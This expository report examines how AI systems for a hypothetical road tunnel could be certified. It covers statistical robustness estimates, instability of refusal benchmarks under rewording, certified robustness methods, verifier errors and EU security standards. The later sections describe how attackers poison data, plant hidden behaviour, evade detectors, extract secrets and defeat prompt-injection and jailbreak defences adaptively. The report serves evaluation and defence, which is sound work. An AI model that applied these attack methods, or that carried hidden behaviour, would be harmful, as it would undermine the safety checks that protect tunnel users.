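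Levy and Perl present this as confirmation that the method is accurate enough for critical systems, but they showed the accuracy and the large time savings on different networks. The aircraft networks had no exact result to compare with. The six artificial networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it would be ten times the miss rate permitted for the tunnel. The two largest errors both made the network look more robust than it was.

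The bell curve is another weak point. Levy and Katz found a bell curve for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images before rescaling. With rescaling, the method gave a score for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. If the images without a score are harder than average, leaving them out makes the network look better than it is.

Levy and colleagues also tested two language models that classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, the confidences did not follow a bell curve even after rescaling, so the method could not guarantee its estimates. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the researchers knew this only because they had tried every possible replacement.

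For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest testing every input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the range of disturbances until the curve fits. Narrowing is legitimate if the certificate clearly states what it leaves out, but a developer could use it to exclude the conditions in which the system behaves strangely. If the hypothetical supplier removes thick smoke from the domain because the calculation fails there, the authority gets a certificate that covers only the easier conditions.

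RoMA also does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks. It treats disturbances as random, like scratches on a lens, so a high score means that few of them cause an error. An attacker searches for those few, for example by designing a printed pattern to hide from the detector.

The first half of the proposal can be used without the second. An authority can publish a limit on missed people and have a laboratory check that a system meets it, using staged incidents and the zero-miss rule, which doesn't assume a bell curve.

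### When the wording changes the answer

The tunnel's language-model assistant also has to be stable, which includes giving the same advice when two operators phrase a question differently. Levy and Perl state that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor rewording. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks*, in which Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) measured something slightly different.

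Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters or the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 open models and had another language model judge the 35,200 answers. The benchmark score differed between the best and worst wordings by at least five percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B.

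So the 5–20% is the range of the total score, not the share of requests for which the answer changed. That share could be larger, because a model may start refusing some requests and stop refusing others, and these changes cancel out in the total. But the gap between the best and worst of 20 results will be fairly wide by chance alone, and only about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger or newer ones. A tunnel supplier might well use a small open model, though, since it can run one on its own servers.

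*SORRY-Bench* (2024) also found that rewording can significantly change how often models refuse. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), which included harmless questions about doctors and nursing homes, models never refused when asked for a list but refused 64–84% of the time when the question was about advice or trust. These questions differ slightly in meaning, so instability doesn't explain the whole difference in refusal rates, but a user would hardly expect such a difference.

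This is a problem for any certificate based on a benchmark. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a model scores 95% with one wording and 85% with another. Whoever picks the wording then decides whether the model passes. Most benchmarks can't show how much the wording matters because they test each prompt separately, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) observes of tests for excessive refusal. This also matters legally because several provisions of the AI Act rely on benchmarks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

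Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks and should require human oversight for high-risk uses. They contrast language models with cars. Engineers understand the forces in a crash, so a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory to predict how a language model will respond when a sentence is changed.

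That is a good reason not to extrapolate from a handful of prompts, but it doesn't rule out statistical testing. Medical researchers can measure how often a drug works without fully understanding why, provided they test it on the kind of patients who will take it. Benchmarks often don't meet that condition. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. It may be impossible to define what people will ask a general chatbot, but the invented tunnel has only a few dozen operators and a limited set of procedures. The authority could collect the operators' real questions, have other people rephrase them, and set a limit on how often rephrasing may change the advice. Twenty versions of one question would still count as a cluster, like frames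 from one video.

### Choosing and certifying on the same data

Even the right formula can give a false certificate if the supplier uses the same test data to choose a version and to certify it. Suppose it trains 59 versions of the tunnel detector, all slightly worse than 1 miss in 1,000, and tests them on 2,995 incidents. Each version has almost a 5% chance of passing with no misses. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one version passes would be about 95%. In practice the versions will tend to miss the same people, which lowers the figure, but it can still be far above 5%. The supplier then submits a version that passed, and its test record doesn't show that 58 others were tested.

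Syed and Yasaei (2026) made a mistake of this kind and corrected it. Their paper, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, deals with alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In their data, 71% of these alarms were false. Their model estimates how likely each alarm is to be genuine, and the software silences those below a threshold. They wanted to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. A higher threshold spares nurses more noise but may silence more genuine alarms.

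An audit found that an earlier draft chose the policy by its observed risk and then certified it using an upper bound on its risk. This does not control the risk, because the search favours policies that happened to do well on the alarms used, and the bound does not account for the search. The corrected version uses Learn-then-Test, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 59 thresholds, each must pass at 0.05/59, or about 0.085%.

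Syed and Yasaei compared the ways of choosing in 15 runs, checking each chosen threshold on alarms that had played no part in the choice:

| How the threshold was chosen | Runs that found a threshold | Runs within the 5% limit on new alarms | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold whose observed risk met the limit | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Upper bound met the limit, no correction for the search | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
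| Upper bound met the limit, with the correction | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

The runs reuse one dataset, so 14 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it appears, but the direction is clear. The correction makes certification considerably less useful, especially when there are many candidates. When Syed and Yasaei chose policies on one part of the data and certified them on another, still correcting for the number of candidates, they found a certifiable policy in seven of 15 runs with 30 candidates, but in only one with 885.

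For the 59 tunnel detectors, the same correction would raise the number of clean incidents required from 2,995 to about 7,070. The supplier could avoid this increase by choosing one detector on old footage, freezing it, and testing only that one on 2,995 new incidents.

The corrected certificate still covers only the average failure rate. The overall rate stayed within the limit, but when the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine.

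## Proving that small input changes cannot alter the output

Statistical tests use randomly drawn images, whereas an attacker can choose which images to submit. In 2013 and 2014, two research groups independently showed that someone can calculate a change to an input, often too small to notice, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. The second group called such inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance.

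During training, an algorithm calculates how the model's error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The attacker applies the same mathematics to the input's pixels, adjusting them to increase the error.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. If a model's score were the sum of these numbers, an attacker who raised each one by 1 would raise the score by 150,528. Random noise that moved each number up or down by 1 would typically change the score by only about 388, the square root of 150,528, because most of the changes would cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why a detector can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail under attack.

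Training a model on adversarial examples helps, but developers can then measure its robustness only against attacks they know. Many defences seemed to work until somebody found a stronger attack. A mathematical proof also covers unknown attacks, at least within a small region around each image.

### The region around one image

The region that a robustness certificate covers depends on how one measures the distance *r* from the original image:

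- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single number. The region is a box, in which every number may move by up to *r*.
- **ℓ2** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The region is a ball, and the attacker can make big changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.
- **ℓ1** is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of ℓ2 changes when pixel brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels.

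### Interval bound propagation by hand

The simplest proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. ReLU, a common operation in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

Let a positive *y* mean "person". For the inputs (1, 0.5) the network gives *y* = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Now let each input vary by up to 0.1:

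1. *x*₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and *x*₂ in [0.4, 0.6].
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. *y* is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The output is always positive, so no change of this size can make the network miss the person. But the range [0.6, 1.4] is too wide. Since both sums are positive, *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The method gives a wider range because it bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, even though they share their inputs. Its upper bound of 1.4 combines the largest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 1.1, with the smallest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.9.

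Because of this error, the method can fail to prove a true claim, though it never proves a false one. If the inputs vary by up to 0.3, the method gives *y* a lower limit of −0.2, which is too low for a proof, although *y* never falls below 0.4. In a deep network, the ranges can widen at every layer until they are too wide to prove anything. Developers therefore often train a network to keep the ranges narrow, or use tighter methods that track how each value depends on the inputs.

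### Exact verification and the ACAS Xu networks

An exact verifier settles the undecided example by splitting it into two cases and showing that the output is positive in both. With a variation of 0.3, *x*₁ − *x*₂ can be positive or negative. If it is positive or zero, *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is negative, *h*₁ is zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Since *x*₂ is then larger than *x*₁, which is at least 0.7, *y* exceeds 1.4.

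Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers skip most of these by first checking whether simple bounds settle a whole group at once. However, Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount, so for the hardest networks every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

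The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the situation and five possible advisories. With so few inputs, engineers can state requirements for whole ranges of situations, such as any intruder that is far away and much slower, instead of starting from one recorded example as they do with images.

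When researchers first checked these requirements, some took seconds, some took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in the latest annual contest settled all 186 cases, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the requirement in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. An engineer may find the refutations more useful than the proofs, because each one gives a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule.

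The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change, so the result doesn't show that the tool could handle a tunnel detector. Whether a tool can prove a property depends as much on the amount of change allowed and the type of network as on the network's size. For three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than two million parameters each, no tool proved any of 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

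The closest match to the invented tunnel detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The property to be proved is that when the input changes slightly, at least one of the boxes it draws still marks the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But the designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one, and the images measure 52 × 52 pixels. A full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many.

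### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works for models of any size. It turns the original model *f* into a new model, *g*, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs *f* on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise added to each number in the image follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

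A tester obtains a certificate for one image as follows:

1. Choose σ.
2. Run *f* on a small batch of noisy copies and note the most frequent answer, say "person".
3. Run *f* on a large new batch, say 100,000 copies, and count how often it answers "person".
4. From that count, calculate a lower limit *p* on the true probability of the answer, for example with the Clopper–Pearson method.
5. If *p* is above ½, issue the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, issue nothing.

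Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Step 3 needs a new batch for the same reason that a supplier shouldn't certify a detector on the same incidents used to choose it. The general formula of Cohen and colleagues is *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)), where *p*B is an upper limit on the probability of the second most likely answer. The shorter formula assumes that this answer gets all the remaining probability.

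Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that, among models with the same *p*, the probability of "person" falls most for one that separates "person" from "no person" by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that model, the probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The probability is at least as high for any other model with the same *p*, so the guarantee holds whatever is inside *f*. They also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

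For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, each number changes by 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level. The noise has a standard deviation of 127 grey levels, so the model has to recognise a person through heavy static to be certified against a change that nobody could see. A printed pattern that strongly alters thousands of pixels is far outside the radius.

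Taking more samples increases the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the tester cannot claim that *p* = 1. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which is the zero-miss formula for incidents applied to agreement instead of misses. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies of a single image, all with the same answer. The tester could increase σ instead, but the added noise makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' models were right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

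A buyer should also check which model the supplier installs, because the guarantee covers the vote and not the original detector. At 25 images a second, even a vote among 100 copies of each image means running the detector 2,500 times a second. If a supplier certifies the vote but installs the plain detector to save computing power, the certificate doesn't cover the system in the tunnel.

### Lipschitz bounds

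The third approach limits in advance how fast the network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the scores by more than *L* × *d*. For ℓ2 distance, the guaranteed radius is then

*R* = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × *L*).

If *L* = 1 and the scores for "person" and "no person" are 0.8 and 0.3, the radius is 0.5/1.41 ≈ 0.35. The tester needs to run the model only once, and the result has no sampling error.

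Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a constant for most ordinary networks, but the product is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is practically zero. Engineers therefore build layers whose constant is 1 and train the network to keep its two highest scores far apart. A large gap between the scores is evidence of robustness only if one also knows how fast it can shrink. Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one small photograph. The ordinary network favored the right answer by 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 was enough to erase that margin. The network with constant 1 had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

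This approach also takes much less computation than smoothing. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares the two on a network that labels every pixel in an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to do better than the Lipschitz certificate, which was over 2,000 times faster at equal robustness. For cameras that run all day, that difference could determine which method to choose. However, smoothing can start from an unrestricted network, which may be more accurate.

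### How many images get a guarantee

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no change within a given radius alters the classification. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Images | Method | Change covered | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
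| CIFAR-10 | Exact verification | Each number by 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Exact verification | Each number by 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | ℓ2 radius 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | ℓ2 radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | ℓ2 radius 1 | 57% | 37% |

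The figures for exact verification come from Ladner and colleagues, those for smoothing from Cohen and colleagues, and the Lipschitz figures from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Spread over a 224 × 224 image, the radius of 36/255 is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value. At that radius, the best ImageNet model in the table has a guarantee for only about four images in ten.

At radius 1, smoothing did better in 2019 than the new Lipschitz model does now, but smoothing's guarantees hold only with high probability and require far more computation. Lipschitz models may catch up, since Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion parameters and found that results kept improving with size. Exact verification can be slow even for models trained to be easy to verify. Of 60,000 attempts on six such models, about 3,000 had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

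*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, up to 85.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method. These are not comparable with the ℓ2 figures in the table. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the model. A certification body would need to know how much error this approximation can add before treating the result as a guarantee for the real model.

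### Language models

The tunnel's assistant is much harder to certify this way. Text has nothing like a pixel's grey level that can be adjusted slightly, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a small change. The attention layers in language models also have no Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no one who has certified a model with such layers at radii comparable to those of the image networks above.

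Most existing guarantees use some form of smoothing. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify models against changes such as synonym swaps. They criticise earlier methods for loose bounds and the heavy computation of repeated sampling, and report improvements on both. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives guarantees for random rewording that keeps the meaning, but leaves extending them to long answers for future work.

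A method called SmoothLLM provided the first formal guarantee against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability, which is more believable but makes the guarantee depend on how accurately that probability is estimated. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers guarantees for generated text, but against tampering with the training data rather than the prompt.

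One set of problems in the verification contest applies proofs to text. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a proof covers only the small network. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

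The hypothetical supplier could have a small classifier choose which written procedure to display. A laboratory could then prove something about how small input changes affect that choice. If the assistant composed its own answers instead, the authority would have to rely on repeated tests with reworded questions.

### Errors in the proving software

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

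The contest would not have caught every false proof, because the organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. For two small image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the designers of this test set had removed most of the images with easily found counterexamples, which made false proofs harder to detect.

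Brau and colleagues describe a worse case, in which researchers examined the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz method, and got it to report guarantees for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits. Attacks within the stated radius succeeded too often for that figure to be correct. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, the constant is too small and the guaranteed radius too large.

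Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, and different chips and software frameworks can round differently. The same weights may therefore give different answers for borderline images on the laboratory's computer and on the servers in the tunnel. A laboratory can reduce these risks by using two independent tools and naming the hardware and software its result applies to. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

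### Certified but wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They accept the mathematics but object that people infer more from it than it proves.

A model's answer can be stable without being useful. Smoothing would certify a model that ignores its input and gives the same answer with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.34 for every image. Similarly, a tunnel detector that always reported an empty road would have perfect robustness guarantees, even though it would miss every obstacle.

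An attacked image can therefore have a certificate too. If somebody alters a camera image so that the detector misses a pedestrian, the altered image may lie well inside a region where the output is "no person". The radius then measures the distance back to an output that might be right. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between outputs, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.

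Publishing the radii can help an attacker. No attack within an image's radius can succeed, so the attacker can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see the certificates. They also note that an attacker need not keep changes small under the chosen measure of distance. A slight rotation or shift can look harmless yet move an image a large ℓ2 distance from the original.

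Critics of these proofs argue that even a partial improvement can create a false sense of security, which may lead people to neglect other protection. That is a fair worry about marketing, but a weaker objection to using the proofs in a laboratory, where people have already labelled the test images. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so a detector that always reports an empty road would score zero on images of people.

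The proofs are also useful for comparison and design. Cullen and colleagues allow that radii might be used to rank risks. If two versions of the detector find equally many people but one has guarantees for twice as many images, an engineer has a reason to prefer that one. A supplier can also see which kinds of image rarely get a guarantee and collect more training data for them. Cullen and colleagues regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information once a system is in operation. The tunnel system could send images without a certificate to an operator, if there were few enough for someone to look at.

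The warning about attackers applies mainly to radii for individual images. An attacker learns little from an overall percentage about where to attack, and one who has stolen the detector's weights can usually calculate the radii anyway.

### What a certification body could write

Suppose verifiers could handle the invented detector, and a laboratory tested it on 2,000 images of people, drawn at random from the agreed operating domain after training had ended. A certification body could then write something like this:

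> Version 4.2 of the detector marked the person correctly in 1,900 of 2,000 images. For 1,240 of them, the laboratory proved that the detector still marks the person even if every pixel value changes by up to one grey level out of 255.

The certificate could add, with 95% confidence, that the same holds for at least 60% of such images in the operating domain. This estimate relies on the random sample, since the proofs cover only the 1,240 images. If the laboratory used smoothing, the certificate should also specify the noise level, the number of copies and the confidence for each image, and state that the supplier must install the voting version.

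The body could not write that the detector is "robust against attack", because a printed pattern changes pixels by far more than one grey level. It also could not say anything about smoke. It would have to explain the remaining 760 images. The detector missed the person in 100 of them. In the other 660 it found the person, but the laboratory has no proof, either because the laboratory found a change that defeats the detector or because the verifier ran out of time. The certificate should count these counterexamples and timeouts separately, since only the counterexamples are known weaknesses.

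## Testing resistance to attack

A proof about changes of one grey level leaves many other attacks possible. In the hypothetical tunnel, somebody could wear a printed pattern, tamper with the footage that the supplier uses for retraining, or get the assistant to reveal an access code. An assessor has to try such attacks on the whole system, including its data and its alarm screen. The EU's planned standard for this work is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a draft of it from May.

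### From assets to acceptance criteria

The draft supports the part of Article 15 of the AI Act that requires high-risk systems to resist attack. Applied to the tunnel, its clauses lead the supplier through these steps:

1. **Circumstances and assets.** It describes where and how the system runs, and what an attacker might want to steal or alter, such as the detector's weights, the training images or the assistant's instructions.
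2. **Vulnerabilities.** It looks for weaknesses that come from using AI. For example, the detector learns from footage that outsiders help to supply.
3. **Threats.** It works out who could exploit each weakness, and how.
4. **Risks.** It combines the likelihood of each attack with the possible harm and decides which risks it can accept.
5. **Measures.** It chooses protection against the remaining risks.
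6. **Tests.** It tests against poisoning, deceptive inputs, loss of confidential data and exploitation of the model. It also has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try combined attacks.
7. **Acceptance criteria.** It judges the results against criteria and documents the whole process.

The draft groups attacks into five classes. The tunnel cases are invented.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Possible case in the tunnel |
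|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates data that the model learns from or looks up | A contractor delivers footage that labels people on the road as "empty road" |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a pre-trained component | The language model that the supplier buys has hidden behaviour |
| Evasion | Designs an input that causes a mistake | Someone wears a pattern that hides them from the detector |
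| Confidentiality attack | Works out secrets, training data or the model itself from its outputs | The assistant reveals an access code from its instructions |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model | Someone discovers that the detector overlooks people next to white vans, and makes use of it |

The draft defines an "adversarial example" as an input with a small change, but "model evasion" includes any input on which an attacker can alter the system's correct behaviour. A laboratory that tried only small changes would therefore leave out the printed pattern, the attack that most worries the road authority.

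For each class, the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Against poisoned footage, the tunnel supplier could accept images only from known sources (prevent) and have a second person label a sample (detect). If the labels differed, it would stop the release (respond), then remove the bad images and retrain from a clean copy (resolve). "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, for example by keeping a separate radar sensor that still picks up stopped vehicles if the detector fails. In security, the word usually has a broader meaning and can refer to any safeguard.

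Language models get additional testing because of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that conflict with its purpose. The attacker can type them directly or hide them in a document that the model will read.

The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, so a stolen maintenance password is outside its scope. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. That flexibility is sensible while the techniques are immature, but assessors may well disagree about what counts as attainable.

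The committee submitted the draft, prEN 18282, for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. Germany's enquiry closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must review the content of a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was cited about three months after publication. At that pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in spring 2027, before the high-risk rules apply to the tunnel detector.

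### ETSI EN 304 223

A supplier that wants a finished European standard can already use EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. It sets out 13 principles, from training staff to deleting old models. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations.

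The difference is important for testing. Developers must test every system they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test it again before deploying it. But the standard only recommends running a new security test after a major update and using independent testers. A supplier could therefore comply with every binding provision on testing without having the detector tested independently.

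The road authority would probably count as a "system operator" and so have duties of its own. Operators choose their safeguards by weighing cost and other considerations, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". The text contains no pass mark for an attack test.

| | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft | Published in December 2025 |
| Systems | High-risk systems under the AI Act; others may use it | AI systems meant for deployment, whatever their risk |
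| Security covered | Only what is specific to AI | Also access control, suppliers, updates and disposal |
| Main addressee | Provider | Developers, operators and those who control the data |
| Acceptance | Criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal | The operator's own risk tolerance |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it | None under the AI Act |

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223, but adoption doesn't make it law. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. The authority could still require it by contract, since it covers the ordinary security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

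### A protection profile for AI

Neither standard is a certification scheme. A proposal presented at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026 could supply one. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* describes a modular Protection Profile that would apply to all kinds of machine learning.

With such a profile, certification bodies could issue Common Criteria certificates for AI systems, and suppliers would all work from the same list of security requirements. If a laboratory used the profile under the EU's EUCC scheme, the certificate could also count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

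The presenters contrast their approach with evaluations that focus on exploiting the model. They propose vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, aimed at the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines. This suits existing laboratories, which already know how to check whether an outsider can replace a weights file. However, a laboratory could find the weights well protected without learning whether a pattern can hide a pedestrian from the model. The authority would need to check whether the profile also requires evasion tests.

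### The attacker that the test assumes

A claim that a system withstood attack means little without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a test, the assessor and the buyer have to agree on at least the attacker's knowledge, access and effort.

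An attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to the full weights, training data and defences. If the supplier sells the same detector to twenty tunnels, someone may eventually obtain a copy, so a laboratory should probably assume the attacker has one. Access is what the attacker can interact with. A person on the road can change only what the camera sees and gets few attempts before someone notices, but with a stolen copy they can practise at home.

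The attacker's effort can change a test's result even if everything else stays the same. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted invented secrets in language models, trained the models to refuse certain requests, and let a search program try to extract the secrets. On average, 82% of the secrets were still safe after 16 questions per secret, but only 51% were after 256, so a supplier could have reported either figure for the same models.

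Someone must also decide how many successful attacks are acceptable. The AI Act lets the tunnel supplier assess its own system, so the supplier will normally decide this unless the authority sets a limit in the contract.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses attacks collected beforehand. In an adaptive test, the attackers study the defended system and revise their methods until an attack succeeds or they run out of time. Several teams have compared the two, mostly on language models like the one behind the tunnel's assistant.

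*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. One was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. Only 2% of attacks in a fixed benchmark had succeeded against it, yet it gave essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. The paper concludes that a defence tested only on fixed benchmarks should not be considered robust.

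Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *SecOPD* (2026), fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 28.9% of cases and a simple adaptive attack in only 5.5%. An attacking model trained against the defence succeeded in 94.0%, almost as often as against a model with no defence (97.9%). A report that gave only the 5.5% figure for adaptive testing would mislead a buyer. Against the paper's own defence, a separately trained attacker of the same type succeeded in 9.0% of cases, though a different type of attacker might do better.

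Attackers can adapt without access to the model's weights. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attackers saw only how the defended system reacted. The paper averages the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence. On one small model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that almost never failed against a fixed jailbreak did so in about one case in three once the attacker adapted.

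Fixed tests can rank defences wrongly as well as overstate their strength, so buyers cannot rely on them even for comparison. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods on the model GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better in fixed tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%.

Confidentiality tests have the same problem. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measured how well an attacker can tell whether particular data was used in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One defence reduced the score to 0.548 against an attacker who ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account reached 0.694.

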